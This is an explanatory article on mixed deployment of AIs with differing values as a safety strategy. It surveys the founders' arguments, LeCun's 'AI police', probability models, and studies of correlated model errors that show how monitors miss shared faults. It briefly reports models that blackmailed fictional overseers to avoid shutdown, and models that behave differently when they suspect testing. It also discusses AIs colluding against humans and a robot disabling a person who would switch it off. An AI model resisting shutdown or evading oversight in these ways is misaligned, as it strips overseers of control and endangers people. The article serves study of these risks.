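# Deploying AI systems with different values together as a safety strategy: the case for and against

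## What mixed deployment means and how the question has been put

Mixed deployment means that AI systems that care about humans operate in the same world as AI systems that do not. Some people see this as a safety strategy. Because nobody can yet guarantee that every powerful AI will treat people well, they hope that the AIs that do will restrain the ones that do not, roughly as police and courts restrain criminals. Others expect the uncaring systems to ally with one another, overpower the caring ones, or fight wars in which people die whichever side wins.

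The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Most of the argument is about future systems that could act on their own for long periods and outperform people at nearly everything. It therefore relies heavily on a few simple models and on analogies, such as those with police forces and corporations.

### The kinds of AI in the mix

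| Kind of AI | What it values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | Human welfare, for its own sake | A medical AI warns patients about a harmful drug although its owner would profit from silence |
| Indifferent | Something else; human welfare has no weight either way | An AI whose goal is to run as many computations as possible takes a town's water for cooling |
| False-friendly | A distorted version of human welfare | An AI keeps everyone safe by never letting anyone leave home |

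An AI that is indifferent to people, rather than hostile, may behave well as long as they are not in its way. In a public debate on Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a robot that gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the reward for fetching the coffee is 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability p. The robot then gets an average reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so its best plan includes pressing the button, even though it was not designed to have hatred or a survival instinct.

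The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that a real robot would have to consider retaliation, perhaps from special protector robots. If the robot's expected loss from retaliation is c, it presses the button only when c is smaller than p. The hope for mixed deployment is largely that other AIs would make c large. They would leave the indifferent AI's values unchanged but change which actions serve those values.

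A false-friendly AI could protect people from another AI and still leave them locked in. For example, an AI that keeps people indoors but has the goal of keeping them alive would have strong reason to fight one that drains their water. Both systems are misaligned, meaning their goals depart from what humans intended, and they are also misaligned with each other.

Caring also differs from obeying. An obedient AI does what its owner wants, so its effect on everyone else depends on the owner. The best-known statements in the debate describe AIs as good or bad without separating care from obedience, which accounts for a fair amount of the misunderstanding between participants.

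One appeal of a mix is that people may not need to know in advance which values each AI has. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include saints who want to help, sycophants who want to please the child in the short run, and schemers who want the money. The child cannot tell them apart in an interview, but might get them to criticise one another and then only have to check basic facts. Karnofsky is unsure that this works, because if one adult accuses another of deceit and the other denies it, the child may soon be unable to follow the argument.

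### What it is not

A million copies of one model do not count as mixed deployment, because they share the same learned parameters. Training gave them all the same values, so if one is indifferent, the others almost certainly are too. This is the extreme case of correlated failure, in which several AIs go wrong together because they share data, methods or a base model. Models from different companies can have the same problem if the companies train on much the same text in much the same way.

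Karnofsky suggests using ensembles of AIs that differ enough from one another to make coordination against humans difficult. He would create some of this difference through rewards. For example, developers might reward one AI for answers that people rate highly, and reward an auditor AI for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. He also notes that similarity may have a benefit, because an AI may find it harder to learn to deceive a near copy of itself than to deceive a person. Having more AIs does not ensure that they differ enough, and how much difference is enough remains an open question.

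Mixed deployment is also often confused with deploying AIs that all care about people but reflect different cultures or politics. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for that kind of variety on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that no company can build a system that everybody regards as unbiased, so developers should release open models that communities can fine-tune (train further) to suit their own values. He also wants all the models to share a minimum set of guardrails that practically everyone would accept. Under this plan, a conservative assistant and a socialist one would disagree about taxes, but both would refuse to help poison a reservoir. In a mixed deployment, some of the systems lack those shared guardrails.

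### A mix by design and a mix by default

No one would deliberately release an indifferent AI if a caring one were available. Deliberate mixed deployment is a response to not knowing which training method produces a caring AI. A developer or government uses several methods and lets the resulting systems monitor each other. Anyone who recommends this has to show that adding systems whose values are uncertain leaves people safer than waiting would.

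In the default version, a mix arises without anyone choosing it, because many developers build powerful systems and only some get the values right. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, an explainer for newcomers to the field, says that people do not currently know how to make a defensive AI robustly good. If that is right, uneven success is one of the more hopeful forecasts, since it is also possible that every developer fails. Someone who expects a default mix does not have to defend it as a policy, and the practical question is whether anything can change the proportion of systems with good values.

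Publishing powerful models for anyone to adapt falls somewhere between the two. The publisher chooses openness, and other people then choose the values.

### OpenAI's founding argument and Alexander's reply

The public debate began with that policy. Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, which they co-chaired. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders asked whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones. They chose the large number, reasoning that competing systems would check each other and that many independent bots would work to stop the bad ones, just as people band together against evil actors. Musk wanted OpenAI to be open for this reason, so that many people could build on its code.

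*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked Sam Altman and Elon Musk whether OpenAI would empower Dr. Evil if he used its technology. Altman replied that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk wanted AI to be, as far as possible, an extension of individual human will.

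In this argument, each AI serves its owner and most owners are decent, so most AIs serve decent ends. Power is assumed to be spread evenly enough for this majority to contain the rest. Alignment here means that each AI is aligned with its owner, and on this view bad AIs are mostly tools of bad people. Altman did allow that an AI could go wrong by itself, but only when he discussed a single, very powerful AI. He did not discuss what happens if many of the widely held AIs go wrong in the same way.

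The founders may not have agreed on how the AIs should treat each other. What appears to be an early draft of the launch announcement, under the working name YC AI, expresses the hope that intelligent agents will cooperate and not try to control each other. Restraining a bad AI is a way of controlling it, so this hope is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer to Levy. AIs that are good at cooperating could also collude against the humans who meant them to check each other.

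Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published his reply within days of the launch. His main complaint was that Musk, Altman and Levy all talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were an ordinary tool. Alexander thought people would be luckier than they had a right to expect if anyone, even Dr. Evil, had usable control over the first superintelligence.

Alexander therefore replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and so works faster. While her research is private, Dr. Good can at least hope to stay ahead by attracting the best researchers. But if her team publishes everything short of the finished system, Dr. Amoral downloads it, finishes first, and produces an AI with no concern for humans. Alexander was arguing about publication, but his point also applies to any mix of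 AIs that arises this way. The early AIs do not fairly represent human decency, because they come disproportionately from developers who skipped testing.

Two further premises support the argument. One is a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability. Alexander imagined an AI that is about as clever as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun on 1 February. He took this seriously because evolution needed some twenty million years to get from cows to early hominids, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. If AI ability jumps like that, giving everyone an AI achieves little, because hardly any time passes between the first useful AI and the point when nobody controls any of them.

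The remaining premise is the control problem. Programs do what their makers told them to do, which often differs from what the makers meant. If Google Maps sends a driver off a cliff, Google can patch it. A system more capable than its makers might recognize that they had meant something else, but continue as before and resist the patch. Tests on a version about as intelligent as a cow would not settle how a superhuman version would behave, because the superhuman version would have many more options.

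Alexander conceded that OpenAI's model made the most sense if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it. In that case, he expected many roughly equal AIs that people could adjust until they cooperated. He still thought the benefit would be small, because Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft, which once looked like an unstoppable monopoly, and governments can break up companies. He also considered some concentration of wealth or power a minor concern compared with the chance of extinction.

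In the decade since, nothing like the one-month jump has happened. By 2025 several developers were competing with models of similar ability, which is closer to the world in which Alexander thought openness defensible. But having close rivals doesn't show that any developer can control a superhuman system, and his worry about control still applies if takeoff is slow. OpenAI moved away from its founding policy, according to LeCun, who complained in a 2023 interview that the company no longer shares its research, as reported in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

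### LeCun's good AIs against rogue ones

LeCun became the best-known defender of the claim that good AI will defeat bad AI. He argued it prominently in 2023, but had already made the claim in his 2019 debate with Russell, as one of several fallbacks in case a designer's safeguards failed. He wrote that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared these defenders to a police force with jurisdiction over AIs, not people. In 2023 he was still pointing out that a simple, specialised thing can kill a smarter one, as a virus kills a human. But the virus is the attacker, so the example could also support the view that attack takes fewer resources than defence, which is one of the points in dispute.

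His fullest statement comes from his 2024 appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He expects superhuman AI to arrive gradually rather than in a single event. Engineers will build systems as clever as a cat or a parrot, then improve them and learn to fit guardrails along the way. Many people will do this, he says, and some will succeed. If another system goes rogue, the good ones can go after it, or in his words, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He also doubts that rogue systems will be common, because he thinks a drive to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in baboons and wolves but not in orangutans.

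In the founders' argument of 2015, Altman's typical villain was a person with an obedient AI. LeCun allows for AIs that slip out of their makers' control, and he expects success to be uneven, so he is describing a default mix. By a good AI, however, he means a controllable one, with one guardrail that makes it obey humans and another that makes it refuse when obedience would hurt other people. Such a system need not value human welfare for its own sake, and a police force of such systems is only as reliable as the guardrails their engineers build.

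Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, raised that difficulty in the 2019 debate. He suggested, as he took Russell to be implying, that defensive robots might leave people worse off, because they carry weapons and can be misaligned too. LeCun also argued that if AI systems became clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives, people could build equally powerful AIs to set those objectives for them. He likened this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network judges the output of another. Bengio observed that such judges tend to be biased. Under LeCun's proposal, people would still have to get the second AI's values right.

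According to AISafety.info, the plan works only if people learn to align the defensive AI reliably and that AI keeps a strong strategic advantage over every unaligned one. The advantage depends on whether available technologies favour attackers (for example, infecting people may be much easier than curing them) and on how much safety work slows the defender down.

In April 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, who thinks it would probably kill everyone. LeCun replied that corporations are already more capable than any individual, and that societies keep them in line with corporate law. Yudkowsky denied that corporations are superhuman in the sense that matters, because humans scale very poorly at hard thinking. All of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, he said,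 but Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a huge crowd of people who had expert guidance.

One reader of the exchange objected that chess is a misleading test because it allows only one move per turn however many people are helping, whereas most real work goes faster with more people. This matters for mixed deployment, where the hope is that many ordinary AIs can contain one exceptional AI. Greater numbers should help with jobs that can be divided, such as watching servers or patching software, but much less with recognising a plan that none of the watchers is clever enough to understand. Critics also disputed that corporations are a success story. The East India Company operated under corporate law, raised armies and took control of a large share of the world's population.

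In 2023 LeCun also remarked that, at worst, no one would find a way to make such systems safe, and developers would then not deploy them. If every developer behaved like that, there would be no rogue AIs to police. The remark assumes that no developer is like Dr. Amoral, whereas the police argument assumes that he or someone like him exists and would lose.

Much of LeCun's confidence rests on his expectation that progress will be gradual, which would give defenders time to learn. He still held that view in April 2026, when he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it (Brown University, 2026). People who expect human-level intelligence much sooner have less reason to rely on defenders who learn as they go.

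### One power or several

Both arguments draw on a contrast between unipolar and multipolar worlds. In a unipolar world, one AI or AI-equipped actor can dominate the rest, while a multipolar world has several powerful AIs or AI-equipped actors, none of which can dominate the others. The technologist Ramez Naam calls these worlds "Singleton" and "Plural". He argues that safety in a singleton world depends entirely on trustworthy people building the system first and designing it impeccably, whereas safety in a plural world comes from broad access and from the checks that billions of people with capable AIs place on one another. Naam thinks history supports only the plural approach.

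The number of powers in a world does not determine the values of its AIs. A multipolar world might contain only indifferent AIs, which would compete without any mix of values, or only caring ones, with no indifferent AIs to restrain. Mixed deployment requires both several powers and differing values. The case for a plural world is a case only for several powers, so the differing values have to come from somewhere else, such as luck, varied training or the variety of owners.

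A multipolar world may also contain only a few AI systems. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a September 2025 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that if there were just a handful of superintelligent systems, they would effectively control everything, from robot armies to the information people see. A handful still counts as multipolar, but it is far fewer than the many AIs Altman describes, and each system's values would matter much more.

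A multipolar world may not stay multipolar. If the defensive AIs coordinate well enough to suppress every rogue, they may amount to what the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an "AI Leviathan". AISafety.info points out that such a coalition could gain uncontested power and become, in effect, a singleton. It could then permanently prevent ruin by misaligned AI, but power would be extremely concentrated. If LeCun's police force worked completely, it would lead to the kind of world that OpenAI's founders set out to avoid.

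Company leaders still argue in these terms. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (August 2026) described a dispute over open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear a small group of gatekeepers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them, and Altman wants to keep the advantages of openness while adding an emergency brake. As Axios presents it, the dispute is about which people hold AI and whether anyone can recall it, and hardly touches on whether the AIs themselves would care about people.

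### AIs against AIs, with humans on both sides

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions an assumption shared by most participants in the debate, that humans would be on one side of a conflict with AIs. In an online discussion, he argued that AIs will be additional agents whose values differ from one another's, as the values of human groups do. Future conflicts would then more likely be between groups of AIs, with humans divided among them, than between AIs and humanity. He did not mean that AIs would simply join the conflicts people have today.

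On this view, misalignment is a relation between two agents. An AI loyal to North Korea is misaligned with the United States and aligned with North Korea, so calling it misaligned means little without saying with whom. Barnett also doubts that differing values explain wars. Agents who want different things can live together lawfully for a long time, and he attributes most wars to the breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace. If he is right, whether a mix of values is tolerable or dangerous depends on how good the surrounding institutions are, whatever the share of caring AIs.

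His critic in the discussion agreed that rogue AIs would quite likely seek human allies, so a conflict might well pit rogue AIs and some humans against other AIs and other humans. But the critic expected the supposedly loyal AIs to be misaligned too, and perhaps not to care much which side won. The critic gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies itself with North Korea. Politics plays a part, but this would not have happened if the AI's makers had been able to give it the goals they wanted.

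Barnett's relational sense fits loyal AIs better than indifferent ones. An AI that gives human welfare no weight is on no human group's side, and a group that allies with it can count on the alliance only while the group remains useful to the AI. For caring AIs, his argument raises the question of whom the AI cares about, which the term "good AI" conceals. An AI that cares about everybody has a reason to stop a war between two coalitions, while one that cares only about its own country's people may have a reason to fight it. Much then depends on what humans do. His critic thought the basic question was how far human groups would stay united in dealing with AIs rather than form separate alliances with them, and considered a united front much less likely given people's existing conflicts.

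## The argument that more AIs mean more chances that one cares

The arguments so far assume that at least one powerful AI will care about people. Frank Adk, a user of the online forum LessWrong, suggested in *Given one AI, why not more?* that if developers build enough AIs, one of them may take humanity's side. He posted the question to find out what was wrong with his reasoning.

Adk imagined a threshold of ability beyond which an AI poses a real risk of human extinction, and asked why people shouldn't push other AIs across it once one has crossed or seems about to. He argued that people have no chance if the only AI past the threshold works to end humanity, but that any other AI past it might support them. He asked whether one such AI might be enough to save everyone, if one is enough to kill everyone. Even if the first AI appears to be aligned, it may be deceiving people or may change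 later, so people still have a reason to want others. He also thought that the other AIs would be so close to the threshold by then that holding them back would have large downsides and little benefit.

Unlike Altman's argument, this one doesn't need a decent majority. It needs only one AI that cares about people and can act in time.

### Replies to Adk

Some respondents objected that no probability is exactly zero. Adk answered that he had meant an extremely low chance, and that his argument works as long as a benevolent AI is more likely to exist than humanity is to survive a single malevolent one. But the benevolent AI also has to defeat, or at least deter, the malevolent one, so the argument depends on the chance that it both exists and succeeds. One respondent also argued that holding the other AIs back may be difficult but is still worth a great deal if it makes extinction much less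 likely.

The respondent who replied in most detail accepted Adk's central point that, all else being equal, it would help to have more AIs with somewhat independent chances of caring about humanity. But the respondent doubted that all else would be equal, arguing that an AI that wants to survive has to fear AIs with other goals. This danger ends only when a coalition of AIs can stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous new one. On this view, humanity survives if some members of the coalition care about it and nothing irreversible happens before the coalition forms.

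Each extra AI threatens both conditions. It might destroy humanity, or defeat the other AIs, before any coalition exists. It also adds another party that has to agree. If the early AIs fail to coordinate, newer AIs that are less likely to care may defeat them. Racing to deploy more systems also leaves developers less time to align the leading ones.

Another respondent suggested dividing control over each decision among several models and giving each a veto. A single caring AI could then block a harmful decision without having to defeat anyone. However, an uncaring model could also veto decisions that help people, and the plan works only for AIs that cannot act outside the shared system.

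A more optimistic respondent thought that AIs were not too likely to collude at critical stages and that having several would probably be good, although a race between them might lead to something reckless. Adk came round to this view after reading several pieces, including an essay by the AI theorist Eric Drexler and Drexler's exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments. He was surprised not to find a better standard argument that AIs would inevitably collude against humans. The best he found was Yudkowsky's claim that AIs could model each other's thinking well enough to cooperate, but humans could not model the AIs well enough to join them. Adk agreed with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that this claim rests on many assumptions.

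### An illustrative model

Adding more AIs raises both the chance that at least one cares about people and the chance of a catastrophe. To see how these trade off, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, suppose that each AI independently has a chance p = 0.1 of caring about people, and that each uncaring AI independently has a chance d = 0.05 of causing a catastrophe that no other AI can stop.

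A given AI avoids causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − p)d, or 0.955, so all n of them avoid it with probability 0.955ⁿ. This includes cases in which there is no catastrophe but also no caring AI. Those have probability ((1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ, or 0.855ⁿ. Subtracting them gives the chance that at least one AI cares and no catastrophe occurs:

(1 − (1 − p)d)ⁿ − ((1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

| Number of AIs | At least one cares | No catastrophe | Both |
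|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The chance that at least one AI cares and no uncaring one has done something irreversible is highest with eleven AIs and then falls. With forty, at least one almost certainly cares, but an uncaring one has probably already done something irreversible. Adk wrote of pushing "a second, third, hundredth AI" over the threshold, but in this model the chance with a hundred AIs is only 0.01, a tenth of the chance with one.

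The case for a second AI is much stronger than the case for a hundredth. Adding a second AI multiplies the chance of success by 1 + (1 − p)(1 − 2d), so it helps whenever d is below one half, whatever the value of p. But the best number of AIs depends heavily on d. If d is 0.2, the chance of success peaks at 0.18 with four AIs, and ten are no better than one.

Whether to add a second AI also depends on what people know about the first. Adding one raises the chance of a caring outcome from 0 to 0.095 if they know the first AI doesn't care, but lowers it from 1 to 0.955 if they know it does. With these numbers, people should add a second AI if they are less than about 68% confident that the first one cares. This supports Adk's worry about deception only up to a point, because good evidence that the first AI cares would be a reason not to add another.

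In the model, the outcome is a failure if a single uncaring AI leaves people alone. If that counted as a success, the chance of success would be 0.955 with one AI and would fall with each AI added. The case for more AIs therefore assumes that, in the long run, people need at least one AI on their side. The model also leaves out the effect of hurrying. If a race halves each AI's chance of caring to 0.05, the chance of success with ten AIs drops from 0.42 to 0.26.

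John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a similar point about added danger in the discussion of his post *Godzilla Strategies*, which compares using one AI to control another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth thinks such plans are brittle because if anything unexpected goes wrong, the city has one or two monsters loose in it. One commenter replied that adding safeguards makes it less likely that all of them will fail together, unless their failures are perfectly correlated. Wentworth answered that this is true only if the safeguards cannot themselves cause a failure. In the model, d is above zero for this reason.

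Another commenter questioned the comparison, arguing that using different AIs to check each other need not mean having more of them, because the alternative to one monster A and one monster B may be two copies of A. This is a stronger version of Adk's argument. If a company is going to run ten powerful systems anyway, the danger from their number is there whether or not they differ. The company only has to decide whether they should differ, and that depends on how much their values would vary.

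### If the AIs all succeed or fail together

Leaving catastrophes aside, if ten AIs each have an independent 0.1 chance of caring, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If instead whatever makes one of them care makes all of them care, the chance is 0.1, the same as for a single AI.

A 10% chance of alignment can mean that about one AI in ten is aligned, or that there is a 10% chance that all of them are. In *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy*, another LessWrong question, the poster asked readers to compare one AI that has a 10% chance of being aligned with groups of 10, 100 and 10,000 AIs in which a tenth are aligned. One reply pointed out that many people would not expect such a group to exist, because they think ordinary training methods either produce aligned AIs or don't, and their 10% only expresses uncertainty about which is true. Someone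 who gives equal weight to this view and to full independence should put the chance that at least one of ten AIs cares at about 0.38.

Independence isn't always an advantage. In both cases one AI in ten cares on average, but when values are shared, either all ten care or none do. Suppose people are safe only if at least six of the ten care, which is roughly what the founders' picture of a decent majority requires. Ten independent AIs then have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of keeping people safe, while ten with shared values have a 1 in 10 chance. Variety helps only if one or two caring AIs can protect people from the others or bargain with them.

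Adding more AIs also cannot make up for a very small p. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that if people could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might win a tenth of the universe for them. But it argues that present methods fall far short of that rate, because developers grow AIs through training and have little control over the goals that result. A thousand AIs could then have a thousand different strange goals, none of which involve flourishing people. In the illustrative model, when p is tiny and d is 0.05, the best number of AIs is about twenty, which multiplies the chance of success by about 7.5, for example from one in a million to 7.5 in a million. This objection holds even if the AIs are completely independent, and Adk does not answer it because he or she assumes a reasonable value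 of p.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the AIs would not be independent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he considered the suggestion that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as humans do. He replied that humans vary enormously, while AI companies broadly share their training and alignment techniques, which may fail in many systems at once. Training is also so expensive that all systems might derive from very few base models (the general-purpose models that developers adapt into products). In that case, a hundred products might provide only three or four independent chances that one cares. He added that even a few misaligned AIs might get past the good ones by using technologies that favour attackers.

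Amodei claims only that a balance of power is not a sufficient answer to AI misalignment, which he does not think is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed but thought Amodei had left out much of the problem. Humans keep some balance partly because each person can be in only one place at a time, has limited abilities, and ages and dies. An AI with enough hardware can run many copies of itself. Mowshowitz therefore expects AIs to vary more than humans in power, even if their values are alike. That would weaken Adk's argument, which depends on values varying and power staying fairly even.

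### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers cannot yet test whether superhuman AIs would share values with one another, but they can test whether current models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

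Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger one, so most of the agreement was also present between models from different companies. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and, on the larger leaderboard, for architecture and size. If this continues, the most powerful systems will also be among the least varied. Models with different company labels can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

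Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that resembles Adk's argument, since each employer is another chance for an applicant. Each of 20 firms ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would agree about them, so the gap overstates the effect of shared error, but it does show that a calculation that assumes independence can be far off.

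Shared mistakes also weaken monitoring. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The marking models therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. An AI that monitors another for dangerous behaviour may likewise miss behaviour it would not recognise as dangerous in its own work.

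Other experiments suggest that mixing models helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasting errors across four model families. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n forecasters with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones. By this formula, ten agents built on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten built on different models to about 2.2.

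Software engineers have met the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. The models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Knight and Leveson had earlier found that human programmers working separately from one specification also fail on the same inputs, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Using AIs from different developers might therefore not be enough to prevent shared failures, even if the AIs had nothing else in common.

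Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He concludes that the three are in effect a single forecaster with some noise. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer "about 50%" every time would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. This makes the 0.77 weak evidence that the models think alike.

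Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a related doubt about the whole literature. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models get all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong. Each scores 50%, so a simple calculation predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions, but they match on all of them. The models look closely linked, though the test alone could explain the pattern. When the researchers allowed for question difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

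Jo and colleagues then found that the correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models looked almost independent because the method had treated their shared weaknesses as hard questions. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as they added models from other companies. For the full set of models, they say they cannot tell whether shared errors come from shared weaknesses or from hard questions. If every available model has the same weakness, there is no model without it to compare them with.

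The correction matters less for mixed deployment than it first appears to, because it concerns why models fail together. People relying on one AI to catch another's failure are in trouble when both fail, whatever the reason. If caring about humans is hard to train into an AI, every developer may fail at it without having copied anyone. The reason does affect what to do, because more varied training methods can reduce shared quirks but may do little about a problem that is hard for everyone.

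In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for the kind of variety that does reduce shared failure. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer and compared this with a chance level that allowed for some wrong answers being especially tempting. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement, the average was about 0.14. The chance level uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the excess may still come from questions that are hard for every model.

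They also compared the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts in two ways. The first measured how much the answers differed in meaning, which had almost no relation to shared failure. The second used file compression, because a compression program can store two texts in much less space together than separately if they follow similar patterns. Tieman and Markou adjusted this measure so that a similar mix of characters would not count as a shared pattern. Shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike. A developer who wants AIs that fail separately could use such a test to choose them, although even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

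### From shared mistakes to shared values

A model's wrong answer in an exam usually reveals a gap in its knowledge or reasoning. Two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook might misdiagnose the same patient, even if one cares about the patient and the other only about the fee. Similarly, models could make identical mistakes in chemistry but have different values, or make different mistakes but be equally indifferent to people.

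Models that make similar errors may also have similar values, because some of the same causes may be behind both. Spiro suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they learn from much of the same internet text, have similar architectures, and go through similar training on human ratings. The same text and ratings also shape how a model treats people. But he did not separate these causes, and companies may differ more in the training that shapes a model's character than in the training that teaches it facts.

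A few studies have looked at values more directly. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as models get larger, their preferences become more alike, even across model families. It suggests that overlapping training data may be the reason. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that most put benevolence, security and self-direction first. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such work, reports that advanced models mostly tend to help others but differ in their value orientations and ethical reasoning. It also reports that prompts that assign a model a character can change the values it displays.

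A strong correlation would be good news if every model really valued benevolence, since all of them would care and none would need restraining. But these tests record only what models choose in questionnaires and short scenarios. A false-friendly AI that wants to keep everyone safe indoors might also score highly on benevolence and security, and an indifferent one could learn to give the answers people like.

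Tests of behavior are more relevant. Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, learned that it was going to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Anthropic ran the same test on leading models from all other major developers, and they often did the same. This suggests that models from rival companies can share a dangerous disposition as well as gaps in knowledge. The experiment does not show why the models behaved that way. A model may also act differently when it suspects it is being tested, and Amodei acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so during some of its pre-release evaluations.

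## How AIs that care about humans would bargain with AIs that do not

A powerful AI that cares about people but can't defeat the other AIs may still be able to make a deal with them. *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs*, a short post by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a large class of AIs that are all indifferent to humans except for one friendly AI, and nobody knows which one it is. When the AIs negotiate, many of the compromises they could reach give most of the universe to whatever the AIs want and a small part, perhaps the resources of a single galaxy, to making human lives happy and meaningful. The indifferent AIs mind losing those resources, but they don't mind how the people live.

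Armstrong then adds a false-friendly AI that aims to keep humans safe by lobotomising them and keeping them in bunkers on medical drips. Giving this AI its own galaxy wouldn't satisfy it, because it would still object to the happy people in the other galaxy running physical and psychological risks that a bunker would prevent. The friendly AI may object just as strongly to the bunkers. This makes compromise much harder, and the two might settle on something like "half-lobotomised humans".

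One commenter asked why a friendly AI would agree to such a compromise. If it can stay friendly while compromising with the laws of physics, as every AI must, why couldn't it do the same with another AI? Armstrong answered that the second AI is an additional constraint, and that fewer AIs would stay friendly under both. His example is an AI that maximises a "soft minimum" of human happiness and human preferences. A soft minimum stays close to the smaller of two quantities but lets a lot of one make up for some shortage of the other. If both are about equally easy to raise, the AI raises both and people do well. But if it has to deal with an AI that loves human happiness and hates human preferences, the two may agree on very happy people who get little of what they want. The first AI can accept this outcome, having acted as a friendly AI would only under the conditions it expected.

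### Why a near miss could be worse than indifference

Armstrong expects false-friendly AIs to come from failed attempts to build friendly ones, so no one will have designed them to trade safely with a real friendly AI. He concludes that the closer a design gets to being friendly, the more dangerous its failure could be. He advises designers to get the design right, but also to make sure that any failure produces an AI that a friendly AI could safely compromise with, in case someone else builds a friendly one in time. For example, the failed AI might be content with its own galaxy of lobotomised humans and indifferent to what happens elsewhere.

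The conclusion applies to a mix of AIs. If there were only one AI in the world, an indifferent one might leave no people at all, and a false-friendly one would not obviously be worse. The danger also falls again as an AI's design gets close to perfect, because an AI that gets almost everything right would object to very little in a free human life, and half-way compromises with it would be mild. The worst partner for a caring AI is one with strong but badly wrong views about how people should live.

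### An example with ten AIs

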